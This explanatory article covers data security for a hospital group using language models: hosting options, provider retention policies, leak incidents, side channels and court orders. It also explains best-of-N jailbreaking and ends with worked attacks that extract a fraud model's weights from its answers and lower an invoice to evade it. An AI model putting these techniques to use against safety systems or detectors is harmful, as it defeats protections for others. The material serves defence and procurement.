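# Keeping AI models and data secure: in-house development, public cloud and hardware isolation

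## What is at stake and where an AI model can run

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large collection of numbers and a program that uses them to turn one text into another. Developers fit the numbers to data during training, and anyone who has the numbers can then run the model. Training and running a model both require a computer, normally one with graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. Whoever runs that computer can in principle read whatever passes through it. An organisation that wants to use AI on confidential material therefore has to decide whose computer to use, and it has other options besides its own machines and the cloud.

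A hospital group might want a short summary of each of the 200,000 clinical letters it handles every month, nearly all of which name a patient and a diagnosis. Language models process text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones and average about three quarters of a word in English. A typical letter is 2,000 tokens long, or about 1,500 words, and its summary is 300 tokens. Each month the model would therefore read 400 million tokens and write 60 million, averaging one letter every 13 seconds around the clock.

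### What there is to protect

A model's inputs and answers are the obvious things to protect. When a model summarizes a letter, the summary tends to keep the most sensitive part, so it deserves the same care as the letter.

Training data are easier to overlook. If the group improves a model by training it on old letters and the summaries its doctors wrote for them, locking the files away afterwards does not fully protect their contents, because language models memorise some of what they train on. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, warns that a model may repeat an organisation's private data in its answers.

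The weights are the model's learned numbers, stored as a set of files. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies the files has the model permanently. Running the model also requires its architecture, which is the structure formed by the kinds of layers, their sizes and how they connect.

How much of this is secret varies. A hospital that runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, needs to protect only its letters and summaries. If it trains that model further on patients' letters, the new weights are confidential too, more because they may contain memorised patient information than because of their commercial value.

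*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, treats the model and the data as separate assets. They often have different owners, who do not trust each other. *SpliTEE* (2026), a paper on private use of remote models, aims to keep the weights from the user and the prompt from the provider. Keeping the model on the provider's server protects the weights, except against attempts to reconstruct them from many answers, which the paper leaves aside. Hiding the prompt from the provider is much harder because the provider's machine has to process it.

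### Who might see it

The hospital group is the data owner and is responsible to its patients for the letters. The model owner may be a vendor such as Anthropic or Google, or the hospital group itself if it has trained its own model. The machine operator administers the computer. On a shared cloud machine, it also controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer among several customers. A vendor that runs its own model on its own servers is both model owner and machine operator.

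A hospital that runs its own machines still has operators, but they are its own employees. *Isolate data from your own operators*, a guide from Amazon's cloud company, AWS, suggests that customers with highly sensitive data consider blocking even their own administrators from accessing the machine.

Outside attackers have no access rights in the system, so they must take over the rights of someone who does or find a flaw that lets them in without any. Other customers of the same cloud also belong in this group. Attoresi's *Confidential computing*, a briefing for the EU's data protection supervisor, lists them with hackers and the cloud provider as parties who might access personal data during processing.

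The hardware maker also plays a part in security, though people seldom think of it. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA have no routine access to customers' data, but every software protection depends on the maker's chips and their firmware, the built-in code that starts them. Hardly any customer can inspect either. Attoresi writes that when a customer relies on the chip itself to keep the operator out, the manufacturer becomes the original source of trust.

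Governments can also demand data. US law requires providers of communication and remote computing services to disclose customer data within their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a valid legal demand, whether the data are stored inside or outside the United States; PolicyRisk's *18 U.S.C. § 2713* reproduces the text. The wording comes from the CLOUD Act of 2018, which never defines the phrase, according to *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020). Storing data in a European data centre therefore does not by itself prevent disclosure if an American company controls the centre. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee the company would never pass French data to the US government without French consent. He added that this had never happened.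 A hospital that owns its machines is still subject to legal demands, but a demand for the letters would normally have to go to the hospital itself, so the hospital would know about it.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption works well for data at rest, which are stored on a disk, and data in transit, which are crossing a network. It scrambles the data with a key, so anyone who steals the disk or taps the line gets nothing useful without that key. Ordinary encryption can't protect data in use, which are the data a processor is working on, because calculations on scrambled numbers give meaningless results.

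Encrypting a letter in transit does not protect it while the model is processing it. The hospital's computer encrypts the letter and sends it to a server, which decrypts it, splits it into tokens and replaces each token with a number. These numbers go unencrypted into the memory of the GPU, which already holds the unencrypted weights. The GPU computes the summary token by token, and the server turns the tokens back into text, encrypts the text and returns it. Even if the encryption works correctly at both ends, the letter is readable in the server's memory for some seconds, and someone in control of the hypervisor or the operating system could copy it. The weights are exposed for longer because they stay in memory for as long as the model is loaded, which may be weeks.

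This gap remains even when customers hold their own storage keys, because the server must decrypt a letter to process it and then holds the plain text. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted data but takes much more computing time. As a remedy, Bartock and colleagues describe the trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that shields a computation from the machine's operator.

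### Five ways to run a model

The easiest option for the hospital is to use a vendor's model through the vendor's own service. The hospital's software sends each letter to the vendor, for example Anthropic, and receives a summary. The hospital has only black-box access, which means it can send inputs and read outputs but never sees the weights. The vendor's servers process every letter in plain text, but this does not mean that an employee reads it. Anthropic keeps the prompts and answers from its most capable models for a time. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it promises that no staff member can read them by default and that only a few approved reviewers can, for example after an automated system flags something. The hospital has to trust this promise, which is backed by a contract.

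Customers can buy the same model through a cloud company in two quite different ways. In the first, the cloud company runs the model, as AWS does on its Amazon Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the vendor's software into accounts that its Bedrock team owns and operates. The vendor cannot enter those accounts, so it does not see prompts or answers. AWS's systems do handle them, and for a few models AWS keeps them for up to 30 days and may review them, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

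A hospital using Claude, Anthropic's model, through Microsoft Foundry would pay through its Microsoft account, but Anthropic would operate the service. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that the service runs either on Microsoft's machines or on Anthropic's own, and that the full range of models is available only on Anthropic's. Responsibility for data can also differ within one cloud. When a customer uses Claude on Bedrock, Anthropic's *API and data retention* names the cloud provider as the data processor, the legal term for whoever handles personal data on another's behalf. For a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS, the processor is Anthropic. Google Cloud sells Claude under both arrangements. A hospital lawyer therefore cannot tell who handles the letters just from the invoice or the choice of cloud.

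The hospital can avoid involving a vendor by renting computers with GPUs from a cloud company and installing an open-weight model or one of its own. It then has white-box access, meaning that it can examine the model's architecture and weights. The cloud company still owns the hardware, and how much it can see depends on how it built its systems. AWS says that its Nitro System, the hardware and software under its rented machines, gives nobody a way to log in to the host or read a customer's memory. It also says that maintenance staff have only a limited set of logged commands, none of which can access customer data. The security firm NCC examined these claims for AWS. A technical barrier of this kind protects data better than a rule telling staff not to look. But AWS still controls the barrier and the premises, and an outside review of the design does not let the hospital check the particular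 machine it has rented.

If the hospital runs the model on its own machines, no outside operator is involved. Letters, weights and summaries stay on the hospital's network, where only its administrators and anyone who breaks in can read them. Some hospitals may have better defences than a large cloud company, but many do not.

The newest arrangement puts a vendor's encrypted model on the customer's machines. The customer wants to keep its data in-house, and the vendor wants to keep its weights secret from the customer, who has physical possession of the server. Google sells its Gemini models this way. In the version that Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes, the customer buys and maintains the hardware, Google supplies and manages the software, and all the data stay on the customer's premises.

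Google Cloud's *How it works* specifies one hardware configuration, a Dell server with two Intel processors, two terabytes of memory and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. A Google technician visits to install the software. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which the processor shields from their host. Google checks over the internet that the right software is running, and if contact fails for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until contact resumes. A hospital that chose this arrangement to keep its letters off the internet would still be unable to summarize them during a longer internet outage.

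The choice of models is narrower too. The same documentation lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, although *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced previews of newer Flash models on more recent GPUs. Google also offers a fully disconnected version, but it runs on hardware Google supplies.

The table below shows what each party could technically read, regardless of what the contract permits. Bedrock and Foundry represent the two forms of buying through a cloud company. An attacker who breaks into any listed party can read whatever that party can, and a state can make its demands of the same parties. Every option in the table also depends on the hardware maker.

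| Arrangement | Who runs the machine | Who can read letters and summaries | Who can read weights and architecture | Who can read letters used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own service | Vendor, sometimes on a cloud company's hardware | Hospital, vendor | Vendor | Hospital; vendor, if it does the training |
| Vendor's model, cloud company in charge (Bedrock) | Cloud company | Hospital, cloud company | Vendor; cloud company holds a copy | Hospital; cloud company, if it does the training |
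| Vendor's model, vendor in charge (Claude in Foundry) | Vendor, on its own or the cloud company's hardware | Hospital, vendor | Vendor | Hospital; vendor, if it does the training |
| Open-weight or own model, rented machines | Hospital runs the software, cloud company the hardware | Hospital; cloud company, if its barriers fail | Everyone, if open-weight and unchanged; otherwise as for letters | As for letters |
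| Open-weight or own model, owned machines | Hospital | Hospital | Everyone, if open-weight and unchanged; otherwise hospital | Hospital |
| Vendor's encrypted model, customer's machines | Hospital owns the hardware, vendor manages the software | Hospital; vendor, if its software sends data out | Vendor; hospital, if the hardware isolation fails | Hospital, if it trains anything |

### What "in-house" can mean

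People use "in-house AI" to mean three very different things. One is training a model from scratch, which means choosing an architecture and learning all the weights from raw text. Moia and colleagues note that this takes so much data that private sources alone are generally not enough, and that most organisations reuse a model someone else has trained. A full year of the hospital's letters, for example, comes to 4.8 billion tokens, while large general models train on trillions.

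Adapting an existing model, usually called fine-tuning, is a far smaller task than training one from scratch. Staff train an open-weight model a little further on a smaller set of examples, such as letters paired with good summaries. Running a model doesn't change its weights. The hospital downloads the files, loads them on a server and sends letters through the model.

What the hospital must protect depends on which of these it does. If it only runs an open-weight model, it must protect the prompts and answers. Fine-tuning adds the training letters and a set of private weights. Training from scratch may also add an architecture worth keeping secret. Retrieval-augmented generation is a halfway case, in which software looks up relevant documents in a database and adds them to the prompt. The weights don't change, but the hospital has another store of patient records to secure.

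TechTarget's *When to run AI on-premises vs. in the cloud* uses "on-premises" broadly, to cover running, training and fine-tuning models on hardware a business "owns, leases or directly controls", including servers in someone else's building. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher interviewed by Daftari (2026) in *The push for AI sovereignty*, warned that a firm can host a model entirely on its own servers and still have little idea of what it might do.

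An organisation can also build a model in one place and run it in another. One mixed pattern TechTarget describes is to train in the public cloud and then run the finished model in-house. A hospital that fine-tuned a model this way could truthfully say that it summarises every letter in-house, even though the thousands of old letters it used for training had passed through a cloud company's machines.

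## How data leak from third-party AI services

When a hospital sends a letter to a vendor's model, copies can remain at several points along the way, some for a day and others until the hospital deletes them. The contract governs what happens to most of these copies, but it offers much less protection against an unsecured database, a court order or an eavesdropper who measures encrypted traffic.

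### The route of one letter

A doctor with forty letters to clear and no convenient tool may paste one into a personal chatbot account, which the hospital's contract does not cover, instead of the approved service. Customer records end up in such tools when employers offer no easy alternative, according to CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*, though it gives no figures. Samsung ran into the problem in spring 2023. Korean media reported that engineers in its chip division pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT twice and the transcript of an internal meeting once, all within about three weeks of getting permission to use it. Samsung soon banned such tools on company devices, but it could not retrieve the text already submitted.

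Personal accounts also have looser terms. Anthropic keeps conversations from consumer accounts for five years if the user allows training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. Zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to keep prompts or answers after processing a request, is for business customers. OpenAI's version excludes the Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

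Small apps built on top of the big models are riskier still. In early 2026, 404 Media reported that a security researcher had accessed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions on to models from several large vendors. The messages were exposed because the app's maker had misconfigured its database. Stronger terms at OpenAI or Google would not have protected those users, because the exposed copy was held by the app's maker.

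Suppose the doctor does use the approved service, and it is OpenAI's API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests. OpenAI publishes detailed terms for the API, so it is fairly easy to trace what happens to the letter.

The first machine to decrypt the letter may belong to a subcontractor. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its American and European regional addresses, and this happens inside the chosen region. OpenAI offers ten regions but promises to run the model inside the region in only three: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. If a hospital picks the United Kingdom, OpenAI stores its data there but may still process the letter, and hold it briefly, somewhere else.

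Subcontractors also receive data that customers seldom think about. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, which OpenAI used for web analytics, and copied the names, email addresses and rough locations of API account holders. The attacker got no prompts or answers, but a list of the employees who manage a hospital's AI account would still help someone send them convincing fake emails.

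When the letter reaches the model, the GPU computes a large set of intermediate numbers from it. OpenAI may encrypt these numbers and keep them on the same machine for up to 24 hours, so that later requests that begin with the same text run faster. This also applies to customers with ZDR. For one model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI's system rejects requests to keep the numbers only in working memory.

OpenAI also keeps an abuse-monitoring log, which can contain the letter, the summary and the scores they got from safety classifiers (programs that look for signs of misuse). By default it keeps the log for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or someone is at risk of harm. ZDR removes the customer's content from this log, but customers have to apply for it and get OpenAI's approval.

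The hospital's own programmers can unknowingly create the copies that last longest. With 200,000 letters a month and no hurry, they would naturally choose the batch service, which takes a large file of requests and returns the answers later. OpenAI keeps batch data until the customer deletes them, and ZDR does not cover batches, uploaded files, fine-tuning jobs or the searchable document stores that retrieval-augmented generation relies on. A hospital could therefore sign a ZDR agreement and still leave every letter on OpenAI's disks by using the batch service.

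Data can also leave through outside tools. If the hospital lets the model consult a drug database on another company's server, that company's retention rules apply to whatever the model sends there, even if the hospital has zero data retention (ZDR) at OpenAI.

Customers most fear that a vendor will train on their data, and the two large vendors both promise not to do so by default. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless a customer opts in, and Anthropic rules out training on business data without explicit permission. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir, which compete with the AI labs for customers, both warned companies in July that the labs could siphon off their know-how. Security experts also told Forlini that a lab could learn about a customer's business in subtler ways than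 training on its data. This is a reasonable worry about any company that holds a large archive of other people's work.

### The 2026 dispute over retention

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring data retention for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that the new rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements.

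The rule applies wherever a customer buys these models, but the retained data are not always stored in the same place. Anthropic says that on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the data stay with the cloud company. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic handles the data, and AWS (2026) tells customers that their data leave its security boundary. A customer with ZDR on Microsoft Foundry has to open a separate subscription to use the models.

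Anthropic argues for retaining data because some attacks cannot be detected from a single request. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 300 versions succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A safety system with access to a month of requests can detect that all 300 came from one customer, which it could not do if each request were discarded after being checked.

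OpenAI agrees that misuse can be hard to recognize from a single conversation. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either conversation alone could come from an ordinary security researcher. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the problem of stolen credentials. A thief who logs in with a hospital's credentials looks like the hospital unless someone can compare the new requests with earlier ones.

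This is a good argument for letting some system look across requests, but a weaker one for having the vendor store them for 30 days. An attacker can wait until the 30 days have passed or split the work between two vendors, and neither company's announcement includes the number of attacks that retention caught and request-by-request checks missed. Anthropic does seem to have believed its own argument, since it predicted in a risk report quoted by Axios that the policy would be unpopular and could damage its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

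Competitors did not follow, and customers disliked it as much as predicted. An adviser who works closely with Anthropic told Forlini anonymously that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction".

Their objections were mostly practical. A company that lets a new vendor hold its data may have to notify all its customers, rewrite contracts and audit the vendor's storage. Some rules also restrict who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and reviewers at an AI company are not among those allowed. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that retention by the provider is awkward to approve under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the special rules for health records.

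For the hospital group, 30-day retention would mean that a copy of about 200,000 letters and their summaries is always outside its control. Anthropic protects that copy better than most providers would. It allows only a few approved reviewers to see the data and records every access in a log that they cannot change. It deletes the data after 30 days unless a safety system has flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. The copy could still be stolen or become subject to a court order, so ZDR would be safer because Anthropic would not keep a copy.

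In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer's prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine them there for patterns across requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of any suspected problem. The customer sees the full alert and decides whether to share anything more. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the data on its own machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

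OpenAI promises that no person at the company reads the content, but its software must read it to find patterns. So the customer is trusting that the software sends out only the narrow signal OpenAI describes. The Next Web noted in August that outsiders could not yet check this claim because the technical details were not public. OpenAI has since produced a white paper, which its API terms cite.

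Those terms also contain exceptions that the August announcement did not cover in detail. OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers after written notice. It can then handle their content in one of two ways. The milder option is to keep the content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, with no human review unless the law requires it. Where OpenAI reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

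OpenAI also scans every customer's images and files for child sexual abuse material. Even under ZDR, it keeps any image its classifier flags for manual review, because US law obliges it to report such material. A children's hospital that sends clinical photographs should ask what happens if one is flagged by mistake.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which closely resembles OpenAI's system, on 1 September after consulting more than 100 customers. The customer can keep the activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, and Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. The flags go to the customer's staff, and EFS does not require review by anyone at Anthropic.

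As The Stack correctly reported, customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but they choose where, so someone keeps a copy in either case. Some coverage made this sound like a retreat, and a hasty buyer could take the title of Willing (2026), *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, at face value.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* page gives the current terms and lists models up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both added on 9 November. Retention for at least 30 days is still the default for every listed model on every cloud. Eligible customers can get ZDR on the three Fable models for their own internal applications, though Anthropic calls this a temporary bridge to EFS and may change or withdraw it. Summarising a hospital's own letters would fit the description of an internal application, but the hospital would have to apply for ZDR or wait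 for an invitation. American hospitals would also need to check which set-ups Anthropic's health-data agreement covers.

EFS is arriving in phases. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. However, the storage that Anthropic names (Amazon S3, Azure Blob Storage and Google Cloud Storage) is rented from cloud companies rather than owned by the customer. A hospital that chose a vendor's API to avoid managing patient data in a public cloud would end up managing it there anyway.

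The hospital would also take on new costs and work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and moving the data. Someone at the hospital also has to read the alerts. A large bank already has staff for this, but a small hospital group may have only one security officer, who also has other duties.

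| Terms | Where a copy stays | Who can read that copy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Fable | With Anthropic, or with AWS or Google Cloud if bought there, for at least 30 days | Automated systems; approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic's temporary ZDR for Fable | No retained copy | Nobody, once the request is finished |
| Anthropic's EFS with customer storage | In the customer's cloud account | Customer; Anthropic's automated systems |
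| OpenAI's API default | With OpenAI, in an abuse log, for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's ZDR | With OpenAI, in an encrypted cache, for up to 24 hours | OpenAI's systems |
| OpenAI's ZDR with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls, plus the same cache | Customer; OpenAI's automated systems |

The hospital may not need any of this, because Anthropic's retention rule covers only its most capable models, and eligible customers can still use the earlier Claude models with ZDR. Summarising a 1,500-word letter does not require a frontier model. Retention is an obstacle for work that only the strongest models can do, and for organisations whose suppliers switch them to the newest model without telling them.

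### Exposed storage

A provider can follow its contract and still expose data by mistake. In 2023 the security firm Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had published a link on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that anyone could download some of their image-recognition models. The link contained an access token that opened an entire Microsoft storage account instead of only the folder with the models.

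Microsoft researchers published an access token that exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. The token also let anyone who had it change and delete files, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in the models that other people were downloading. The researchers first published a token in July 2020, and when it expired they extended it to 2051. Microsoft cancelled it two days after the security company Wiz reported the problem in June 2023. Microsoft said that no customer data were involved.

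In January 2025 Wiz found a database belonging to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, open to the internet with no password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chat histories in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's own systems. The entries went back to 6 January, about three weeks before Wiz published its findings. DeepSeek closed the database quickly after Wiz reported it. Wiz had found it within minutes by routine scanning, so others may have found it first.

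These were logs, which engineers make to find faults and then forget about. A customer who read only the promise about training would not have known that the DeepSeek log existed. Short retention helps against this kind of accident because an open database exposes only what is still in it. Masking patients' names before sending a letter also helps. A hospital's own server can be left open in the same way, and the hospital would then be solely responsible.

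### Flaws between customers

Providers serve many customers, or tenants, on the same machines and rely on software to keep their data apart. On 20 March 2023, that separation failed at ChatGPT. OpenAI's servers used a pool of shared connections to fetch users' data from a fast temporary store. If a user cancelled a request after the server had sent it but before the server had read the answer, the answer stayed in the connection and went to the next user who got that connection. Some people saw the titles of strangers' conversations, and some may also have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

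That was an accident, but Wiz showed in 2024 that an attacker could cross the same kind of boundary on purpose. Replicate runs models that its customers upload, and an uploaded model can contain any program. Wiz uploaded one that gave its researchers control of the container (the sealed-off compartment) in which it ran. The container shared a network connection with another program that was already logged in to a central queue of requests from all customers. By inserting its own commands into the open connection, Wiz could have read or altered other customers' prompts and results. Wiz told Replicate about the flaw in January 2024, and Replicate fixed it. Wiz saw no sign that anyone had used it.

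The Replicate attack depended on customers being able to run their own code on shared infrastructure. A service that only accepts and returns text gives an attacker fewer options, although the ChatGPT bug leaked data without an attack. A cloud that rents out GPUs is closer to Replicate, because customers run their own code on it. In July 2025, Wiz described a flaw in the NVIDIA software that connects containers to GPUs. The flaw let a malicious container take over the whole machine with three lines of configuration. On a shared machine, the attacker could then have reached other customers' data and models.

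Hardware isolation can reduce this exposure, and remote attestation lets a customer check which software a protected machine started with. Most customers of a text-only service have no such check, so they rely on the provider to have designed the service securely and on researchers, such as those at Wiz, to find vulnerabilities before attackers do.

### Courts and governments

A court can order a provider to keep data it promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and on 13 May 2025 the judge handling evidence ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper wanted to search the logs for users who had obtained its articles through ChatGPT. The order covered chats on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, including those that users had deleted themselves, and the outputs of API customers without a zero data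 retention (ZDR) agreement.

OpenAI objected and lost at first. Its duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. A hospital using the API on default terms would have expected OpenAI to delete each letter within 30 days. If the hospital sent 200,000 letters a month, OpenAI would instead have kept about 900,000 of them over that period because of a case unrelated to the hospital.

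The court then ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from consumer accounts, with identifying details removed. A second judge upheld that order in January 2026. Identifying details are hard to remove, particularly from a conversation about a rare disease in a small town.

The preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. This is the best evidence that the promise of ZDR has practical value. ZDR does not rule out a future order to start recording, but such an order would require much more of a provider than one that forbids deletion.

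If a hospital's data are stored in its own cloud account, as under EFS, a litigant has a reason to request them from the hospital, just as with letters on the hospital's own machines, and the hospital can object. But the cloud company still stores the data. The CLOUD Act covers orders to preserve or disclose data that an American provider controls anywhere in the world, and US courts can forbid the provider to tell the customer about a demand. Encrypting the data with keys that the cloud company does not hold protects against such orders better than storing the data in Europe does.

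### What encrypted traffic and shared caches give away

An eavesdropper who cannot decrypt a connection can still see the size and timing of its packets. Most chat services stream their answers, sending each word or small group of words as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but leaves their length almost unchanged, so the packets' sizes and timing depend on the answer.

Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft tested how much this pattern reveals in *Whisper Leak* (2025). They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed them with more than 11,000 unrelated questions and sent them to 28 language models. They trained a classifier to pick out the money-laundering questions using only packet sizes and timing. The classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly for many of the models.

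A real eavesdropper would face far more unrelated traffic, so the researchers also estimated how well the classifier would work if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic. For 17 of the 28 models, it could still find between 5% and 50% of the target conversations with no false alarms. An internet provider, or a government that controls one, could use such a classifier to list people who ask about a banned subject, though it could not read what they wrote.

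Eavesdropping is less of a threat to a hospital than to a dissident, because an eavesdropper already knows that a hospital sends medical text. McDonald and Bar Or did not try to tell one diagnosis from another. The hospital can also turn off streaming, since nobody is watching the summary appear word by word. An eavesdropper then sees little more than the summary's total length. Several vendors, including OpenAI and Mistral, responded by adding random padding to each piece of a streamed answer.

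The caches that speed up repeated prompts can leak in a similar way. If a provider shares one cache among all its customers, an attacker can guess at another customer's prompt, send the guess, and time how long the response takes to start. A quick start suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford used repeated timings and a statistical test to check for shared caches, and found them at seven providers.

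The attacker has to guess the text from the first word onwards, so nobody will recover a whole clinical letter this way. Standard forms are easier to guess. If every request opens with the same instructions, followed by a patient's name, an attacker who knows the instructions could try names one at a time. Confining each cache to a single customer stops outsiders from doing this, and the provider loses only some speed.

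### Questions for a provider

A hospital's lawyer and programmer should ask these questions together, because the lawyer may not know about the batch endpoint and the programmer may not have read the clause on withdrawing ZDR.

1. Which endpoints and features will we use, and does ZDR cover each of them? Ask separately about batches, uploaded files, fine-tuning, document search and outside tools.
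2. If someone has to keep a copy for safety monitoring, where is it, who holds the keys, and which of your automated systems can read it?
3. When may a person read our letters, who employs that person, and can we see the access log?
4. Can you withdraw ZDR or move us to a model that requires retention? How much notice would we get, and could we stay on the older model?
5. Which subcontractors decrypt our requests, and which ones receive our staff's names and addresses?
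6. In which country does the model run, as opposed to the country where you store the data?
7. Do we share caches, queues or GPUs with other customers? When did an outside firm last try to break through the separation, and may we read its findings?
8. What could you hand over today if a court ordered you to produce everything you hold about us? Will you tell us about a demand whenever the law allows it?
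9. Can we switch streaming off, and do you pad streamed answers if we leave it on?
10. How soon after discovering a breach will you tell us, and will your logs show which letters it exposed?

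## What an attacker gains from knowing the model

A hospital group's in-house model is harder to attack if the group trained it from scratch and outsiders can't query it, because attackers then don't know its structure. But few hospitals have such a model. If the hospital fine-tuned a public model, attackers can download the original and practise on it. If outsiders can send inputs to the model, they can learn a good deal about it from its answers.

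Some attackers want to copy the model so that they don't have to pay for it or build their own. Others want to manipulate how the model handles a particular input, for example to get a fraudulent invoice past a fraud detector. Knowing the model's structure helps much more with manipulating it than with copying it.

### White-box access and gradients

Suppose the hospital group has a small model that picks out suspicious invoices for a clerk to check. It uses two inputs: x₁, the amount in thousands of dollars, and x₂, the number of invoices the same supplier has already sent that month. Its output is p, the probability that the invoice is fraudulent. The model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds there is:

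log(p/(1−p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below it. Training produced the weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1.2 and the constant b = −3. The clerk sees every invoice with p above 50%.

A dishonest supplier who has already sent one invoice this month sends another for $4,000. The log-odds are 0.5 × 4 + 1.2 × 1 − 3 = 0.2, so p is 55% and the invoice goes to the clerk. A supplier with white-box access, who can see the weights, knows that each thousand dollars adds 0.5 to the log-odds. An invoice for $3,000 would lower the log-odds to −0.3 and p to 43%, so nobody would look at it.

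The gradient lists how fast the output changes as each input changes. For the log-odds of this model, it is the two weights, 0.5 and 1.2. In a neural network, the gradient depends on the input values, and calculating it means working backwards through all the layers, which requires the architecture and the weights. One calculation covers every input. For a picture with 10,000 pixels, an attacker without the weights would need about 10,000 queries, changing one pixel at a time, to learn the same thing.

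Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the output. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two photographs of a stop sign that look identical to a person, but a neural network classifies one of them as a yield sign. Text is harder to attack this way because a word can't change by a tiny amount, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacements might work.

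White-box access also lets the attacker work unobserved. Someone who has the weights can make a million attempts on their own computer, and the hospital's logs will record only the one that worked.

### Recovering a small model from its answers

An attacker with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read outputs, may be able to work out the weights anyway. Suppose the hospital group lets suppliers check an invoice on a web page before they submit it, and the page displays p. The supplier tries three invoices:

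| Amount | Earlier invoices this month | p on the page | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 | 7.59% | −2.5 |
| $2,000 | 0 | 11.92% | −2.0 |
| $1,000 | 1 | 21.42% | −1.3 |

The first two rows differ only by $1,000, so w₁ is −2.0 − (−2.5) = 0.5. The first and third differ only by one earlier invoice, so w₂ is −1.3 − (−2.5) = 1.2. Putting w₁ into the first row gives b = −2.5 − 0.5 = −3, so the supplier now has the whole model.

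A logistic regression with d inputs has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are enough to recover them if each query adds new information. Three invoices for different amounts, all with no earlier invoices, would reveal nothing about w₂. Rounding the probabilities does little to protect the model here. If the page displayed 8%, 12% and 21%, the supplier would get 0.45, 1.12 and −2.89, which is accurate enough for planning.

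In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied logistic regressions they had trained on public data. They needed 41 queries per model on average and 113 at most, and each copy gave the same classification as the original on every input they tested. At Google's prices at the time, the theft would have cost less than ten cents. The price didn't depend on how much data had gone into the model, so spending years collecting records would not make a company's model more expensive to steal.

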